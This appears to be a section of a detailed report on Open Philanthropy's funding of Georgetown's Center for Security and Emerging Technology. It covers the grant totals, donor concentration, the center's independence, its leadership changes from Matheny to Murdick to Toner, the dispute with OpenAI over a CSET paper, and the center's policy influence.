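The Wilson Center shows that an established institution could also train people fairly cheaply. Its three awards from 2018 to 2020 came to about $1.26 million. In June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) announced its sixth fellowship series on AI, apparently part of the program Open Philanthropy was funding. The series consisted of six online Friday sessions between June 12 and July 24, covering the basics of AI and machine learning and their implications for security. The discussions were off the record, which may have made it easier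 for participants to ask basic questions.

Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to expand this kind of teaching. According to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, it later recommended about $2 million over two years for a program for congressional staff and other policymakers. Six sessions can help an official ask better questions, but they won't produce a specialist, whereas months of research at a place like CSET might. Open Philanthropy wanted people who could eventually take important policy jobs, and a research center was the better choice for this, though not necessarily a new one.

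Data science is probably the best argument for a large team. Toner told ChinaTalk about the problem of getting a computer to recognize, across a huge body of text, that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both belong to Google. Once a team has solved such a problem, every later project on companies can use the result. CSET also analyzed about 2,800 AI contracts from the Chinese military. A grant of $116,744 for one scholar at CNAS could not have paid for that kind of work, and few donors who fund single reports want to pay for shared data.

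Toner thinks other think tanks have since adopted parts of CSET's model, citing RAND's large program on emerging technology and the translations and data graphics that CSIS now publishes. She takes this as proof that the model works. The same evidence also suggests that established think tanks could have done similar work if someone had paid for it and shown them how. RAND is a poor test of either view because Matheny has run it since 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave it $10.5 million to spend at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

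The new center was a much bigger risk than grants to existing organizations, where Open Philanthropy could start small and stop if the work disappointed. Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* records the $67,000 planning grant to CISAC in September 2020. Open Philanthropy followed it with $365,361 for a study of hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability. At CNAS, it began with the two grants for Danzig's work. In 2020 it added $24,350 for planning and the $116,744 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. In July 2022 it recommended about $5.1 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

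Matheny could hardly have recruited a former chief judge and a senior CIA analyst with a planning grant. He needed to offer several years of secure funding, so Open Philanthropy had to commit $55 million before CSET had published anything. The cautious approach would also have been slow. Five years passed between Open Philanthropy's first grant to CNAS and the $5.1 million award, which still came to only about $1.7 million a year, less than a sixth of CSET's annual average.

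## How independent the center is of its main funder

Open Philanthropy had its best chance to influence CSET before the center opened, when there were no other donors and few staff who might have objected. It is harder to tell how much influence it has had since. A funder can choose a think tank's director, ask for particular research or suggest that another grant may follow. It may not need to do any of these if the staff already share its views. Critics of the grant rarely separate these possibilities, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

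### What the parties promised in 2019

The main public statements about the launch promised that CSET would be nonpartisan, but not that it would be independent of its funder. Georgetown University announced that the center would deliver "nonpartisan analysis and advice," and Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* grant page described CSET's plans in almost the same words. Muehlhauser's blog notice was too short to discuss independence from the funder. The Hoya interviewed Matheny and Dean Hellman, but its article mentions no limit on the funder's role.

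In 2019, the only public commitment to the center's independence was its description as "nonpartisan." A nonpartisan center favors neither political party, but it can still take its priorities from a donor. Georgetown may have thought a university's academic freedom didn't need stating, and Georgetown and Open Philanthropy may have made each other promises in private.

The Washington Post reported on the day of the launch that Moskovitz and Tuna were the main source of the grant, and cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz was worth more than $10 billion.

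The grant agreement would show what rights came with the money, but it does not appear to be public. The grant page lists only the amount, the term, the center's goals and the funder's reservations. At least the later funding has written terms, because CSET announced in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had "completed agreements with university officials" to increase its support. Those documents could show whether Open Philanthropy may read drafts, approve a new director or stop paying early. Without them, outsiders have to judge the center's independence from its published rules and what it has done.

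### CSET's current rules

CSET now makes a much more explicit commitment. Its *Funding Policy* describes independent analysis as central to the center's mission and states that CSET takes money from donors who respect its "intellectual independence." Its research agenda comes partly from questions that "policymakers and other leaders" bring to it, and partly from its own staff, who look for subjects on which more data would help. Donors have no stated role in setting the agenda, although "other leaders" could include a donor.

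The policy is more a statement of principle than a set of procedures. It does not limit how much of the budget one donor may supply, and it has no rule on whether donors may see or comment on unpublished work. A researcher who received an unwelcome call from a donor could cite the principle but would find no instructions for what to do next.

CSET also says that it does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, though its publications may include researchers' views on which actions would promote security. In practice, this rule allows close work with policymakers. Toner told ChinaTalk that from the beginning the staff had sought out the relevant ones, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she put the rule less strictly, saying the center was "not primarily there to do advocacy."

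In 2025, three CSET analysts argued in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" if it temporarily stopped states from regulating AI. CSET (2026) reprinted the passage in its annual report for 2025. Most readers would probably call that advocacy, even if nobody at CSET lobbied for a vote. The rule therefore gives limited protection against a donor who wants to promote a policy, because the donor can get much of what it wants from analysts who sincerely recommend that policy.

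CSET is subject to Georgetown's Financial Conflict of Interest Policy, and its employees must also tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships or material interests that might overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register, which it reviews biannually and whenever a new project starts. If there is a conflict, the project lead and the director of people and operations can require a disclosure in the report, take the person off the project or choose another remedy.

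These rules are sensible for an analyst who owns shares in a chip company or sits on an outside board, but they do much less about a conflict that everyone at the center shares. If most salaries depend on one donor, no one can solve the problem by stepping aside. The register is also internal, so outsiders can't see how often CSET has found a conflict or what it did about it.

### Choosing the director

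Open Philanthropy's influence was greatest in the choice of Matheny. Its case for the grant relied on him, and it warned on the grant page that it would reconsider its support if he left. Georgetown seems to have had less say in choosing him. Hellman told The Hoya that the university's connections had attracted "the group working on this," which suggests that the founders brought Georgetown a project that already had a leader.

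Nothing public suggests that Open Philanthropy had a veto over later directors. CSET's 2025 announcement that Toner would take over quoted Hellman, whose school houses the center, and did not mention the funder. But Toner and Murdick both belonged to the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised in 2019, so everyone who has run CSET came from a small group that the funder had looked at before recommending the $55 million.

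Small organizations often promote from within, and this one had good reason to, since Murdick and Toner knew the staff and the work. But the funder's initial choice of leader has therefore had a lasting effect without the need for another choice. Hiring an outside director with different views on AI would be a much better test of whether Open Philanthropy's support depends on who is in charge.

In October 2025 CSET launched a six-member advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce. Respected outsiders might give a director more influence in a disagreement with a donor, though advisory boards usually can't hire or dismiss anyone.

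### Directing the research

Open Philanthropy has left CSET freer to choose its research than at least one smaller donor did. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant record from November 2019 shows $2 million over two years for a single program, CyberAI, on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Hewlett described four initial subjects for the program: an introduction to the field, offensive operations, defensive operations and the risk of accidents. Open Philanthropy's two 2021 grants were for general support and listed no projects.

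Open Philanthropy did express a preference about CSET's field. Good Ventures recorded that the August 2021 money was "particularly for its work on security and artificial intelligence." Open Philanthropy also noted on the founding grant page that CSET's initial focus on AI matched one of its own priorities. CSET would presumably have had to justify leaving AI for an unrelated subject, but its staff could choose their questions within AI.

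Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that many of those questions came from officials. By 2025 CSET had teams working on cybersecurity, biotechnology, the workforce, Chinese technology transfer and military uses of AI. It was also studying national security in space and had built a tool that shows where the United States trains people in AI and cybersecurity and where employers need them.

Someone worried mainly about an AI catastrophe would probably not have commissioned this list of topics. Open Philanthropy has a separate program on biosecurity and pandemics, so biotechnology is closer to its interests. But work on space and workforce data is not an obvious way to prevent the accidents and arms races it wrote about in 2019. The breadth of the work is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy does not closely direct the center, though a funder might accept a wide range of projects as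 long as the few it cares about go ahead.

Direct interference by a donor would leave traces, such as comments on a draft or an email asking the center to study a topic. Such traces are more likely to be in the center's or Open Philanthropy's correspondence than in government files, the source of the documents that the Washington Examiner obtained about Buchanan.

### The prospect of another grant

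In the 2021 announcement of Open Philanthropy's enlarged grant, Murdick said the money let CSET's researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." He added that experts shaped the agenda and evidence guided the findings.

Many think tanks depend on small grants, each of which pays for a particular report by a particular date. Their researchers have to keep finding new sponsors and may choose subjects that are easy to fund. CSET, by contrast, could spend money on shared data, translators and projects whose value was not yet clear. A researcher with several years of secure funding can also drop a question that turns out to be dull, which is harder when a donor has paid for an answer.

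But short deadlines and dependence on one donor are different problems. A long grant reduces the pressure during its term and concentrates it on the decision about the next grant. Murdick was also speaking in a press release that thanked the main funder and called the grant its "vote of confidence" in CSET's work and "policy outcomes."

That phrase is more troubling than anything in the funding policy. If CSET's leaders believe that Open Philanthropy rewards policy outcomes, they have a reason to aim for outcomes it will like. The wording was CSET's, and Open Philanthropy may have judged the center on other grounds, but CSET could adjust its behavior even if it is wrong about what Open Philanthropy wants.

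The size of the incentive depends on how easily CSET could replace the money. Its 2026 donor list allows a rough estimate. The list groups donors into bands by how much they gave, and only Open Philanthropy is in the top band, for $10 million or more. Its three grants through 2021 total $101.92 million. The other 29 entries could have given anything between the bottom and the top of their bands:

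| Band | Entries, without Open Philanthropy | Least they could have given | Most they could have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $9,999,999 | 6 | $6.0 million | $60.0 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 1 | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 6 | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 10 | $0.15 million | $2.0 million |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | 6 | $0.015 million | $0.09 million |
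| All bands | 29 | About $8 million | About $66 million |
| Open Philanthropy's share of the total | | About 93% | About 61% |

The calculation assumes that the list covers all gifts since 2019, that each entry is one donor, and that Open Philanthropy has made no grants to CSET since 2021. A later grant would raise Open Philanthropy's share. If the other donors' bands cover only recent years, the estimate is too high, because it compares their recent gifts with everything Open Philanthropy gave from 2019 to 2021. The list may also be incomplete. CSET thanked the Public Interest Technology University Network for its support in 2021, but the network isn't listed.

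Open Philanthropy's true share is probably nearer the top of the range. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the six donors in the band that starts at $1 million, and they are unlikely to have all given close to $10 million. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the six, gave CSET $275,000 for one year in October 2024 in addition to the CyberAI grant, and the two grants total about $2.3 million. If all six gave about that much, Open Philanthropy's share would be between 84% and 87%. This estimate relies on one donor's grants to guess at the other five, but no better evidence is available.

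CSET expected the Open Philanthropy money to cover 2019 to 2025, an average of about $14.6 million a year. Over the same seven years, all the other donors together gave between about $1.1 million and $9.4 million a year. Even at the top of that range, they could not have replaced Open Philanthropy's funding for CSET, which had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021. These averages don't show who is funding CSET in 2026, after the period those grants were meant to cover.

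CSET's leaders evidently wanted more sources of funding. Murdick wrote in the center's annual report for 2023 that it would be "diversifying our funding" in 2024. That can be slow. Hewlett's 2024 grant, for example, equaled about 2% of Open Philanthropy's average annual giving to the center.

New donors also have their own interests. Google.org and the Musk Foundation have each given at least $1 million. Apple, Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI have given smaller amounts, and Nvidia, whose chips are central to the debate over exports to China, is in the lowest donation band. Open Philanthropy has no product to sell, although Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. If technology companies replaced half of Open Philanthropy's money, CSET would depend less on any one donor but more on the industry it studies.

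### Toner and the shared outlook

Helen Toner is the closest personal link between the two organizations. As an analyst at Open Philanthropy, she advised officials and other funders on AI policy, according to Georgetown University. She also investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant for Danzig's work, and she joined CSET's founding team after nine months in Beijing.

From the start she had a large part in deciding what CSET would study. CSET credits her with helping to define its long-term priorities, and by 2025 she was also running a CSET program that gave out several million dollars for technical research. Think tanks don't usually make grants, and this work resembles what she had seen at Open Philanthropy. She has run the center since September 2025.

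She was promoted to run CSET more than six years after she arrived, and people in Washington change jobs often, so none of this means that she takes instructions from a former employer. A shared outlook is a likelier form of influence. She and her old colleagues learned to think about AI in the same place, so they may agree on what matters without discussing it. The circle of people involved is also small. For example, Open Philanthropy funded outreach about Danzig's report and cited the report in its case for CSET, and Danzig is now one of the center's smaller donors.

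Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she had her "feet in two worlds." She came from the AI safety community, where many people expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) fairly soon, but most of her team at CSET did not share that expectation. The host, Jordan Schneider, described the center as ideologically neutral and noted that it had never published a report predicting such a system by 2027.

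This is useful evidence that the center was not full of people who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns about advanced AI, even after six years with it as the main donor. But Toner was also hiring someone to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and hoped to do more on the subject. After a review of CSET's strategy, she announced that work on the security and governance of frontier AI would expand in 2026 as one of four priorities. The others were the Chinese and American technology industries, the military's adoption of AI, and a project to map scientific research.

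CSET is moving closer to the subject that first interested Open Philanthropy, under a director who used to work there. A critic could reasonably see the funder's influence in this. Toner instead said that the distance between existing systems and hypothetical ones had shrunk in two years, so CSET could now study the question with evidence. Any think tank working on AI would have had reason to do the same as the models improved. The change would be stronger evidence of the funder's influence if CSET had made it in 2020, when officials were skeptical and there was less to examine.

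### Research at odds with the funder

The best evidence of CSET's independence would be Open Philanthropy giving it another grant after a report that the funder clearly disliked. No such case is on record, but the two have sometimes differed in emphasis.

In the annual report for 2023, Murdick praised his staff for bringing evidence to debates that could "drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance." Compute is the processing power used to develop and run AI, and Open Philanthropy had been paying to build up the field of AI governance since 2015. Murdick named nobody and may have had officials or companies in mind, but it's hard to complain of groupthink in AI governance without including some of Open Philanthropy's other grantees. The remark shows that CSET's director felt able to publish a mild criticism of a field his main funder supported, though not of the funder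 itself.

The difference is wider on competition with China. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make the risks of AI much worse. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition." Toner testified to a House subcommittee on protecting trade secrets in AI, and another team warned that China's varied approach to developing advanced AI could threaten American leadership. This work fits a center that answers security officials' questions, and it does not seem to follow the 2019 grant page closely. But it doesn't prove that CSET defied Open Philanthropy, which may not have objected and may have changed its own mind about the rivalry.

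The article opposing a halt to state regulation may not be a further departure from the funder's views. Open Philanthropy feared in 2019 that CSET would bring on regulation too early, but by 2024 Muehlhauser thought the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation. The funder and some of the center's analysts had apparently moved in the same direction, possibly for the same reasons.

A narrower suspicion is that CSET's work served Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which wanted to keep export controls. Toner told 80,000 Hours that CSET's research in 2019 had focused on the machines that make chips. She thought there was a solid case for restricting those machines, because very few companies can build them and China could not easily find a substitute. She was less sure about restricting the chips themselves. She said that policy involved more tradeoffs and that its supporters had never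 agreed on its goal.

An organization working for Anthropic's benefit would probably have been more enthusiastic about the chip controls. But Toner did not oppose them, and she thought the most sensible reason for them was to keep China from building very advanced AI. Her comments are better evidence that she had thought about the question for herself than that CSET would resist its donor.

### Altman's complaint about a CSET paper

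The most public test of CSET's independence came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit from 2021 until late 2023 (Fortune, 2024). In October 2023, she and her co-authors published a CSET paper called *Decoding Intentions*.

The paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. CSET summarized the answer as "costly signals," statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it later backs down. A government might publicly commit to testing its models, which would make it embarrassing not to, or spend money it can't recover on testing facilities. Two of the three case studies are about governments, and the third covers companies that develop and release large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

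Altman objected to that part. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have set off. It praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, for holding back its chatbot Claude at first.

Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, retold a New York Times report on Altman's email about the paper. Altman had reprimanded Toner for putting the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as academic work. Unnamed sources told the Times that Altman had also raised removing her from the board. In November the board dismissed him, citing concerns about his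 candor. He returned within days, and Toner left.

Murdick defended his researchers, telling Axios (2023) that they had wanted to offer companies and governments ways to signal intentions they could not abandon without losing something. He said the paper looked mainly at governments and included companies as examples, some of which had gone well while others were still uncertain. He denied that CSET started its projects with an ideology. He also said he was concerned that people who wanted to maximize profit from AI now had an edge.

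The episode is good evidence that CSET would publish criticism of a powerful company, even when a co-author sat on that company's board, and that its director would defend the work under pressure. Toner later told 80,000 Hours that losing her reputation in Silicon Valley threatened her less than it did other board members because her career was in Washington. Open Philanthropy's money may have helped, because CSET did not need OpenAI's support to pay its staff in 2023. The libel threat from the Chinese company BGI was a similar test, because it also came from a company that a CSET researcher had written about.

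However, a company that CSET studies is in a very different position from a donor that provides most of its funding. The comparison between the two AI companies can also be read less favorably, because Moskovitz still held his stake in Anthropic when the paper came out. CSET, which got most of its money from him and Tuna, had praised a company he partly owned and criticized its competitor.

None of these accounts suggests that Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy asked for the comparison or knew about it beforehand, and critics had described Open Philanthropy as tied to OpenAI as well. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was also an obvious example for a paper on costly signals. But because the company criticized was a competitor of one the donor had invested in, we can't tell from the paper whether CSET would be as critical of Anthropic, or of Open Philanthropy itself.

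## Renewed funding after Matheny left

Matheny left CSET about two years into a five-year grant, so Open Philanthropy had to decide how to apply its promise to reconsider its support. About six months later, it recommended another $38.92 million for the center but did not publish its reasons.

### The change of director

Open Philanthropy had already added to the founding grant while Matheny was in charge. In January 2021 it recommended $8 million in general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* names Matheny as the center's leader and describes the money as a supplement to the original grant, particularly for work on security and AI. It doesn't state the new grant's term or explain why CSET needed more money with three years of the first award left.

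Matheny left within a few weeks. In a report on its first three years, CSET dates his White House appointment to February 2021. CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021), posted on March 9, says he had "just taken on" a senior position in the White House science office. Both dates could be right if the administration chose him in February and he started in early March.

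According to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director for national security in the White House science office, and the National Security Council's coordinator for technology. MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the same three titles.

CSET was meant to prepare people for jobs like these. Open Philanthropy had listed Matheny's departure as a risk, but it had also wanted the center's staff to move into important policy roles, as its director had just done. His departure was therefore less of a setback than if he had gone to a private company or fallen out with the university.

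Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, took over as interim director. CSET named him permanent director in July 2021. In August it started a biotechnology program and announced $38.92 million in new funding from Open Philanthropy over three years.

### Whether Open Philanthropy reconsidered

Open Philanthropy had never promised to withdraw if Matheny left, or to publish its decision, so it did not break its word by making the new grant. But there is no public evidence that it reconsidered its support. The description of the August grant on the Good Ventures site does not mention Matheny, Murdick or a change of leadership, although a similar description seven months earlier had included a sentence on Matheny and his career.

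The grant's timing is suggestive but fits more than one explanation. Large grants take Open Philanthropy months to prepare, so talks about this one may have begun before Matheny left or soon afterward. If they had already begun, Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy lists as the August grant's investigator, could hardly have ignored the departure. Open Philanthropy also made the award only a month after CSET announced a permanent director, perhaps because it wanted to know who would be spending the money. But Georgetown may have wanted to settle the leadership and the budget before the academic year began.

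The terms of the grant show little sign of doubt. Open Philanthropy gave general support, which leaves the most discretion to the people in charge, and gave more per year than before. A worried funder could have paid for one more year, funded only particular projects or asked for a say in later appointments. The grant covered three years instead of five, but Open Philanthropy had explained the length and size of the first grant partly by the needs of a new center, and CSET was no longer new.

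Open Philanthropy had a reasonable case for continuing. A founder matters most when an organization has no staff or reputation, and by August 2021 CSET had staff and a reputation. Murdick had also belonged to the team that Open Philanthropy praised in 2019, but that praise was for his technical and government experience. Open Philanthropy had also backed Matheny for his outlook, and it had not written anything similar about Murdick. It may have satisfied itself privately about Murdick's outlook. It may also have relied on Toner, its former analyst, who stayed on as director of strategy.

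A skeptic could answer that the 2019 warning never had much force. After spending $55 million to create an institution, a funder has strong reasons not to let it shrink, whoever runs it. Muehlhauser's internal case for the August grant would show which explanation is more accurate. Open Philanthropy did what it had said it would do if he compared Murdick's views on AI risk with Matheny's there.

CSET's later work gives some indication of whether its plans still suited the funder. In 2021 Toner and a colleague, Zachary Arnold, published a policy brief on AI accidents, the danger Open Philanthropy had thought security officials neglected. CSET then made testing AI systems a priority for 2022 and after. In 2022 it launched the Foundational Research Grants program, which CSET (2023) says funded technical research on subjects such as making increasingly general AI systems operate as intended.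 In July 2023 it held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced systems.

All of this is closer to Open Philanthropy's original concerns than CSET's early work on visas. The project most like Matheny's own work at IARPA was Foretell, a website where nearly 2,000 people had made more than 27,000 forecasts on questions about technology and security, but by the end of its third year CSET was preparing to hand the site over to another organization. Still, the center seems to have moved toward the funder's interests after Matheny left. Toner probably had a good deal to do with that, since she directed both the strategy and the research grants. CSET may have become less dependent on Matheny's outlook partly because Toner, who had a similar one, was still there.

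### What the 2021 money added up to

The three grants on Open Philanthropy's pages total $101.92 million. CSET announced in August 2021 that Open Philanthropy had agreed to increase its grant by $42 million, which would bring "total funds" to more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The totals are close, but the $42 million increase does not match either of the 2021 grants or their sum of $46.92 million.

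| Calculation | Total | How it fits CSET's statement |
|---|---|---|
| $55 million + $8 million + $38.92 million | $101.92 million | Passes $100 million, but the August increase is $38.92 million |
| $55 million + $42 million | $97 million | Uses CSET's increase, but falls short of $100 million |
| $55 million + $8 million + $42 million | $105 million | Passes $100 million, but is $3.08 million above the published grants |

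CSET may have counted about $3 million of the January money as part of the new agreement, which would explain the whole difference. Its figure for total funds may instead have included money from all donors, since $97 million plus the Hewlett Foundation's $2 million and some smaller gifts would come to about $100 million. Or the parties may have agreed on $42 million and later reduced it, since Open Philanthropy has changed the amounts of other grants after making them.

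The $97 million in the second row is also the Washington Examiner's figure. The newspaper may have added $42 million to the founding grant and left out the January award. The sum of the published grants is more reliable because it comes from the organization that recommended the money and agrees with the donor list in CSET's report for 2023, which shows Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the band for gifts of $100 million or more.

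Sources differ on the period the funding covers. A bibliography on the Effective Altruism Forum dates CSET's announcement to August 25, 2021, and lists a headline that puts the funding at more than $100 million "over five years." The announcement's text refers to 2019 through 2025, which is seven calendar years. There are five years from 2021 through 2025, but the total includes money that Georgetown had been receiving since 2019. The headline in Longterm Wiki's *New Grant Agreement Boosts CSET Funding to More than $100 Million*, a machine-made record, ends with "Through 2025" instead. CSET used similar wording in its own timeline a few months later, so it probably corrected the headline.

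The awards rose from $11 million a year under the founding grant to about $13 million a year under the August 2021 grant, an increase of roughly 18%. CSET's budget did not necessarily grow by the same percentage, because the newer grant's three years, if counted from August 2021, would overlap with the last years of the founding grant. They would end in August 2024, well before the end of 2025.

CSET may have planned to spend the founding grant and the $8 million by the end of 2022, a year earlier than first intended, and the $38.92 million from 2023 to 2025. Its funding from Open Philanthropy would then have fallen from about $15.8 million a year to $13 million. This schedule fits all the dates, but neither organization has published one, and the actual spending may have been less regular. CSET had hired quickly, and if it was spending ahead of plan, it would have needed more money two years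 into the five-year grant.

### The record against the three goals

When Open Philanthropy renewed its support, it could judge CSET on about two and a half years of work. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. These figures don't show whether CSET changed any decisions in Washington, but they do show that the money had created the capacity described on the founding grant page, an outcome that was not certain in 2019.

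The center's best example of work toward its first goal, assessing technology in other countries, is an estimate of Chinese spending. People in Washington had been repeating that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research and development. In 2019 CSET's researchers concluded that this was probably about ten times too high. The White House later cited their analysis, according to CSET's report. In the same report, CSET quotes Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research director, who recalled people in Defense Department meetings using CSET's work to argue that China was "not 10 feet tall."

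This is better evidence of CSET's influence than a count of its reports, because it involves a specific error, a correction and officials who used the correction. It is also relevant to Open Philanthropy's worry about arms races, since an exaggerated estimate of a rival's spending gives officials a reason to race. However, CSET chose the example and the quotation for its own publication, and neither identifies a decision that changed as a result.

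The center also built material that other researchers could use. By the end of its third year, it had 357 translations of documents from China and Russia and a collection of about 240 million scholarly papers. It had published 118 of the translations but could not release the rest because of copyright. In 2021, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a government center for translating foreign documents, and CSET called the proposal a vindication of its model. The legislators saw the same need, but the bill is not evidence that they learned of it from CSET.

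The second goal was written work and briefings for policymakers. For 2023, CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers," but about half of these were with journalists. The total included over 300 briefings, over 300 media interviews or quotations, and eight appearances as witnesses. The briefings alone averaged more than one per working day.

Congress asked the center for advice on parts of three defense and intelligence bills that became law, and by the end of 2021 committees had invited its experts to testify a dozen times. Lawmakers usually stop inviting experts they don't find useful, so this is fair evidence of a good reputation. It is weaker evidence of influence, because a committee may invite a witness who already agrees with its leaders.

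CSET makes a bolder claim about immigration. In January 2022 the Biden administration let more foreign graduates in technical fields stay to work and changed the criteria for visas for people of extraordinary ability. The center noted that it had first recommended such steps in 2019 and 2020. Those recommendations don't prove that CSET caused the changes, since universities and technology companies had also wanted easier visas for years. The officials' drafts and emails would show whether they had CSET's proposals when they planned the changes.

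Some of the citations are also less independent than they look. A White House report on supply chains in June 2021 drew heavily on the center's work on semiconductor workers, but Matheny was working at the White House by then. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which cited CSET too. The White House and the commission may well have chosen the best research available, and few people had studied the subject. Still, citations from people with no ties to Matheny would be stronger evidence that the work persuaded readers on its merits.

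### Staff who moved into government

The third goal was to prepare people for policy jobs, and it has the clearest results. CSET employed 95 staff and 78 students in its first three years. By the end of that time, 19 of them had gone into public service, or about one in nine, counting those who still worked at CSET. In 2022 four more researchers began one-year fellowships at agencies such as the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce.

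The most senior moves are the weakest evidence about the center's training. CSET noted that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Matheny had run a government agency before he worked at the center. People with careers like these could have entered the administration from almost any think tank.

Junior staff are a better test, though the cases CSET published are mixed. Saif Khan, a technology lawyer, joined in 2019, became a specialist in semiconductor supply chains, and then went to the National Security Council on loan from the university. He had no obvious route to that job from his earlier career, so the center probably made a real difference for him. Cindy Martinez went to the Pentagon's AI office after working at CSET as a student, but she had already advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland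 Security. The center gave her time to learn about AI, which is useful but a smaller change.

A proper estimate would require comparing CSET's alumni with similar people who applied and did not get a place. CSET has not published such a comparison. The estimate would also require tracking what the alumni did in office, because a government job counts as a benefit only if the person in it makes better decisions than someone else would have.

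### Founders Pledge's assessment

Founders Pledge is the only outside organization known to have published an assessment of CSET's influence in these early years. CSET gave it two case studies of CSET's effect on policy, and Founders Pledge was able to publish one of them, on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The Defense Department issued the principles in early 2020. CSET researchers had taken part in workshops while officials were drafting them, and the supporting documents list two members of CSET as consultants. Two of the principles relate to the center's work, one calling for the responsible use of AI and another for its development to aim at reliability, safety and security.

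Founders Pledge found no detailed study of whether the principles were valuable or how CSET had shaped them, and it thought their effect on the safety of AI systems remained to be seen. It took the two names in the documents as "some evidence" of the center's reputation and its ability to influence people in security. That caution seems right, because a consultant may have written a sentence of the final text or only attended a meeting, and the Pentagon could have adopted the same principles without either person.

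The assessment is also a weak guide to the center after 2021. CSET had chosen the case studies, and the recommendation rested mainly on Matheny's ability, a reason that no longer applied once he left. Founders Pledge also left open whether a young organization could have a large-scale effect and how much of its funding gap other donors would fill. Open Philanthropy's August grant largely answered the second question.

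### The four reservations in hindsight

Open Philanthropy's first fear, that 2019 was too early for useful advice, now looks exaggerated. CSET's work on Chinese spending and semiconductors was useful to officials at the time and did not depend on predicting what advanced AI would be like. Open Philanthropy may still have been right about the larger risks. The center's first six years were mostly preparation for questions such as the use of AI to automate AI research. CSET held a private workshop on that subject in the summer of 2025 and wrote that it was still "largely absent from policy conversations."

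There is also little sign that CSET brought on early regulation of AI. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes research on how agencies could use their existing powers instead of waiting for comprehensive federal rules, which Congress had not passed. Export controls on chips are the more serious test of Open Philanthropy's reservation, which mentioned government involvement in general as well as regulation. The controls are a heavy form of government involvement that people from CSET helped to bring about, and whether they did harm is disputed.

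The third risk came true when Matheny left, but the center kept its funder, filled his post from within and continued to grow, reaching 63 full-time staff in 2023. Open Philanthropy appears to have overestimated how much the center would need him after the first two years. He may still have been important at the start, when his reputation helped attract the staff who later kept the center running.

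Open Philanthropy's last reservation was that unforeseeable problems might arise. Some did, including a libel threat from a Chinese company and a public dispute with OpenAI's chief executive, but the center kept publishing.

### Money and leadership since 2021

There is no public record of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, making another grant to CSET after August 2021. In July 2025, its web page for the founding grant linked to the two 2021 awards but to no later grant to the center. The center's report for 2023 mentions only the founding grant and a "second significant grant" in 2021, apparently counting the January and August awards as one.

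The 2025 report is more informative because it lists gifts made that year. It does not list Open Philanthropy under either of its names. The largest donors were Craig Falls and Google.org, who each gave at least $1 million. The report groups gifts into bands, and the lower limits for all donors add up to $2.4 million. The actual total could be several times higher, so it is unclear from the list whether other donors had made up for Open Philanthropy's average of about $14.6 million a year.

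Open Philanthropy may still have given CSET money in 2025, even though its name is missing for that year. If Georgetown received an installment of the 2021 grant that year, CSET may not have counted it as a new gift. Open Philanthropy could also have made a grant that it has not published. CSET's cumulative donor list does not date the gifts, so it doesn't show whether any arrived in 2025.

The gap in the record makes the 2019 promise harder to test. When Open Philanthropy made its funding decision in August 2021, Matheny had left only months before, and his staff and most of his plans were still in place. In deciding whether to fund the center after 2025, the funder would be judging what others had made of it. If Coefficient Giving has let its support lapse, it may have lost confidence in CSET or concluded that a well-known center could raise its own money. It has not explained its position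 publicly.

Toner became CSET's interim executive director on September 2, 2025, when Murdick left. CSET praised his leadership in its announcement but gave no reason for his departure. He stayed at the university as a professor of the practice, working on AI in education, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

Toner was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, and Georgetown University described her that way in May. By August, her profile on CSET's site listed her as executive director. Neither the university nor the center appears to have announced the exact date of her permanent appointment.
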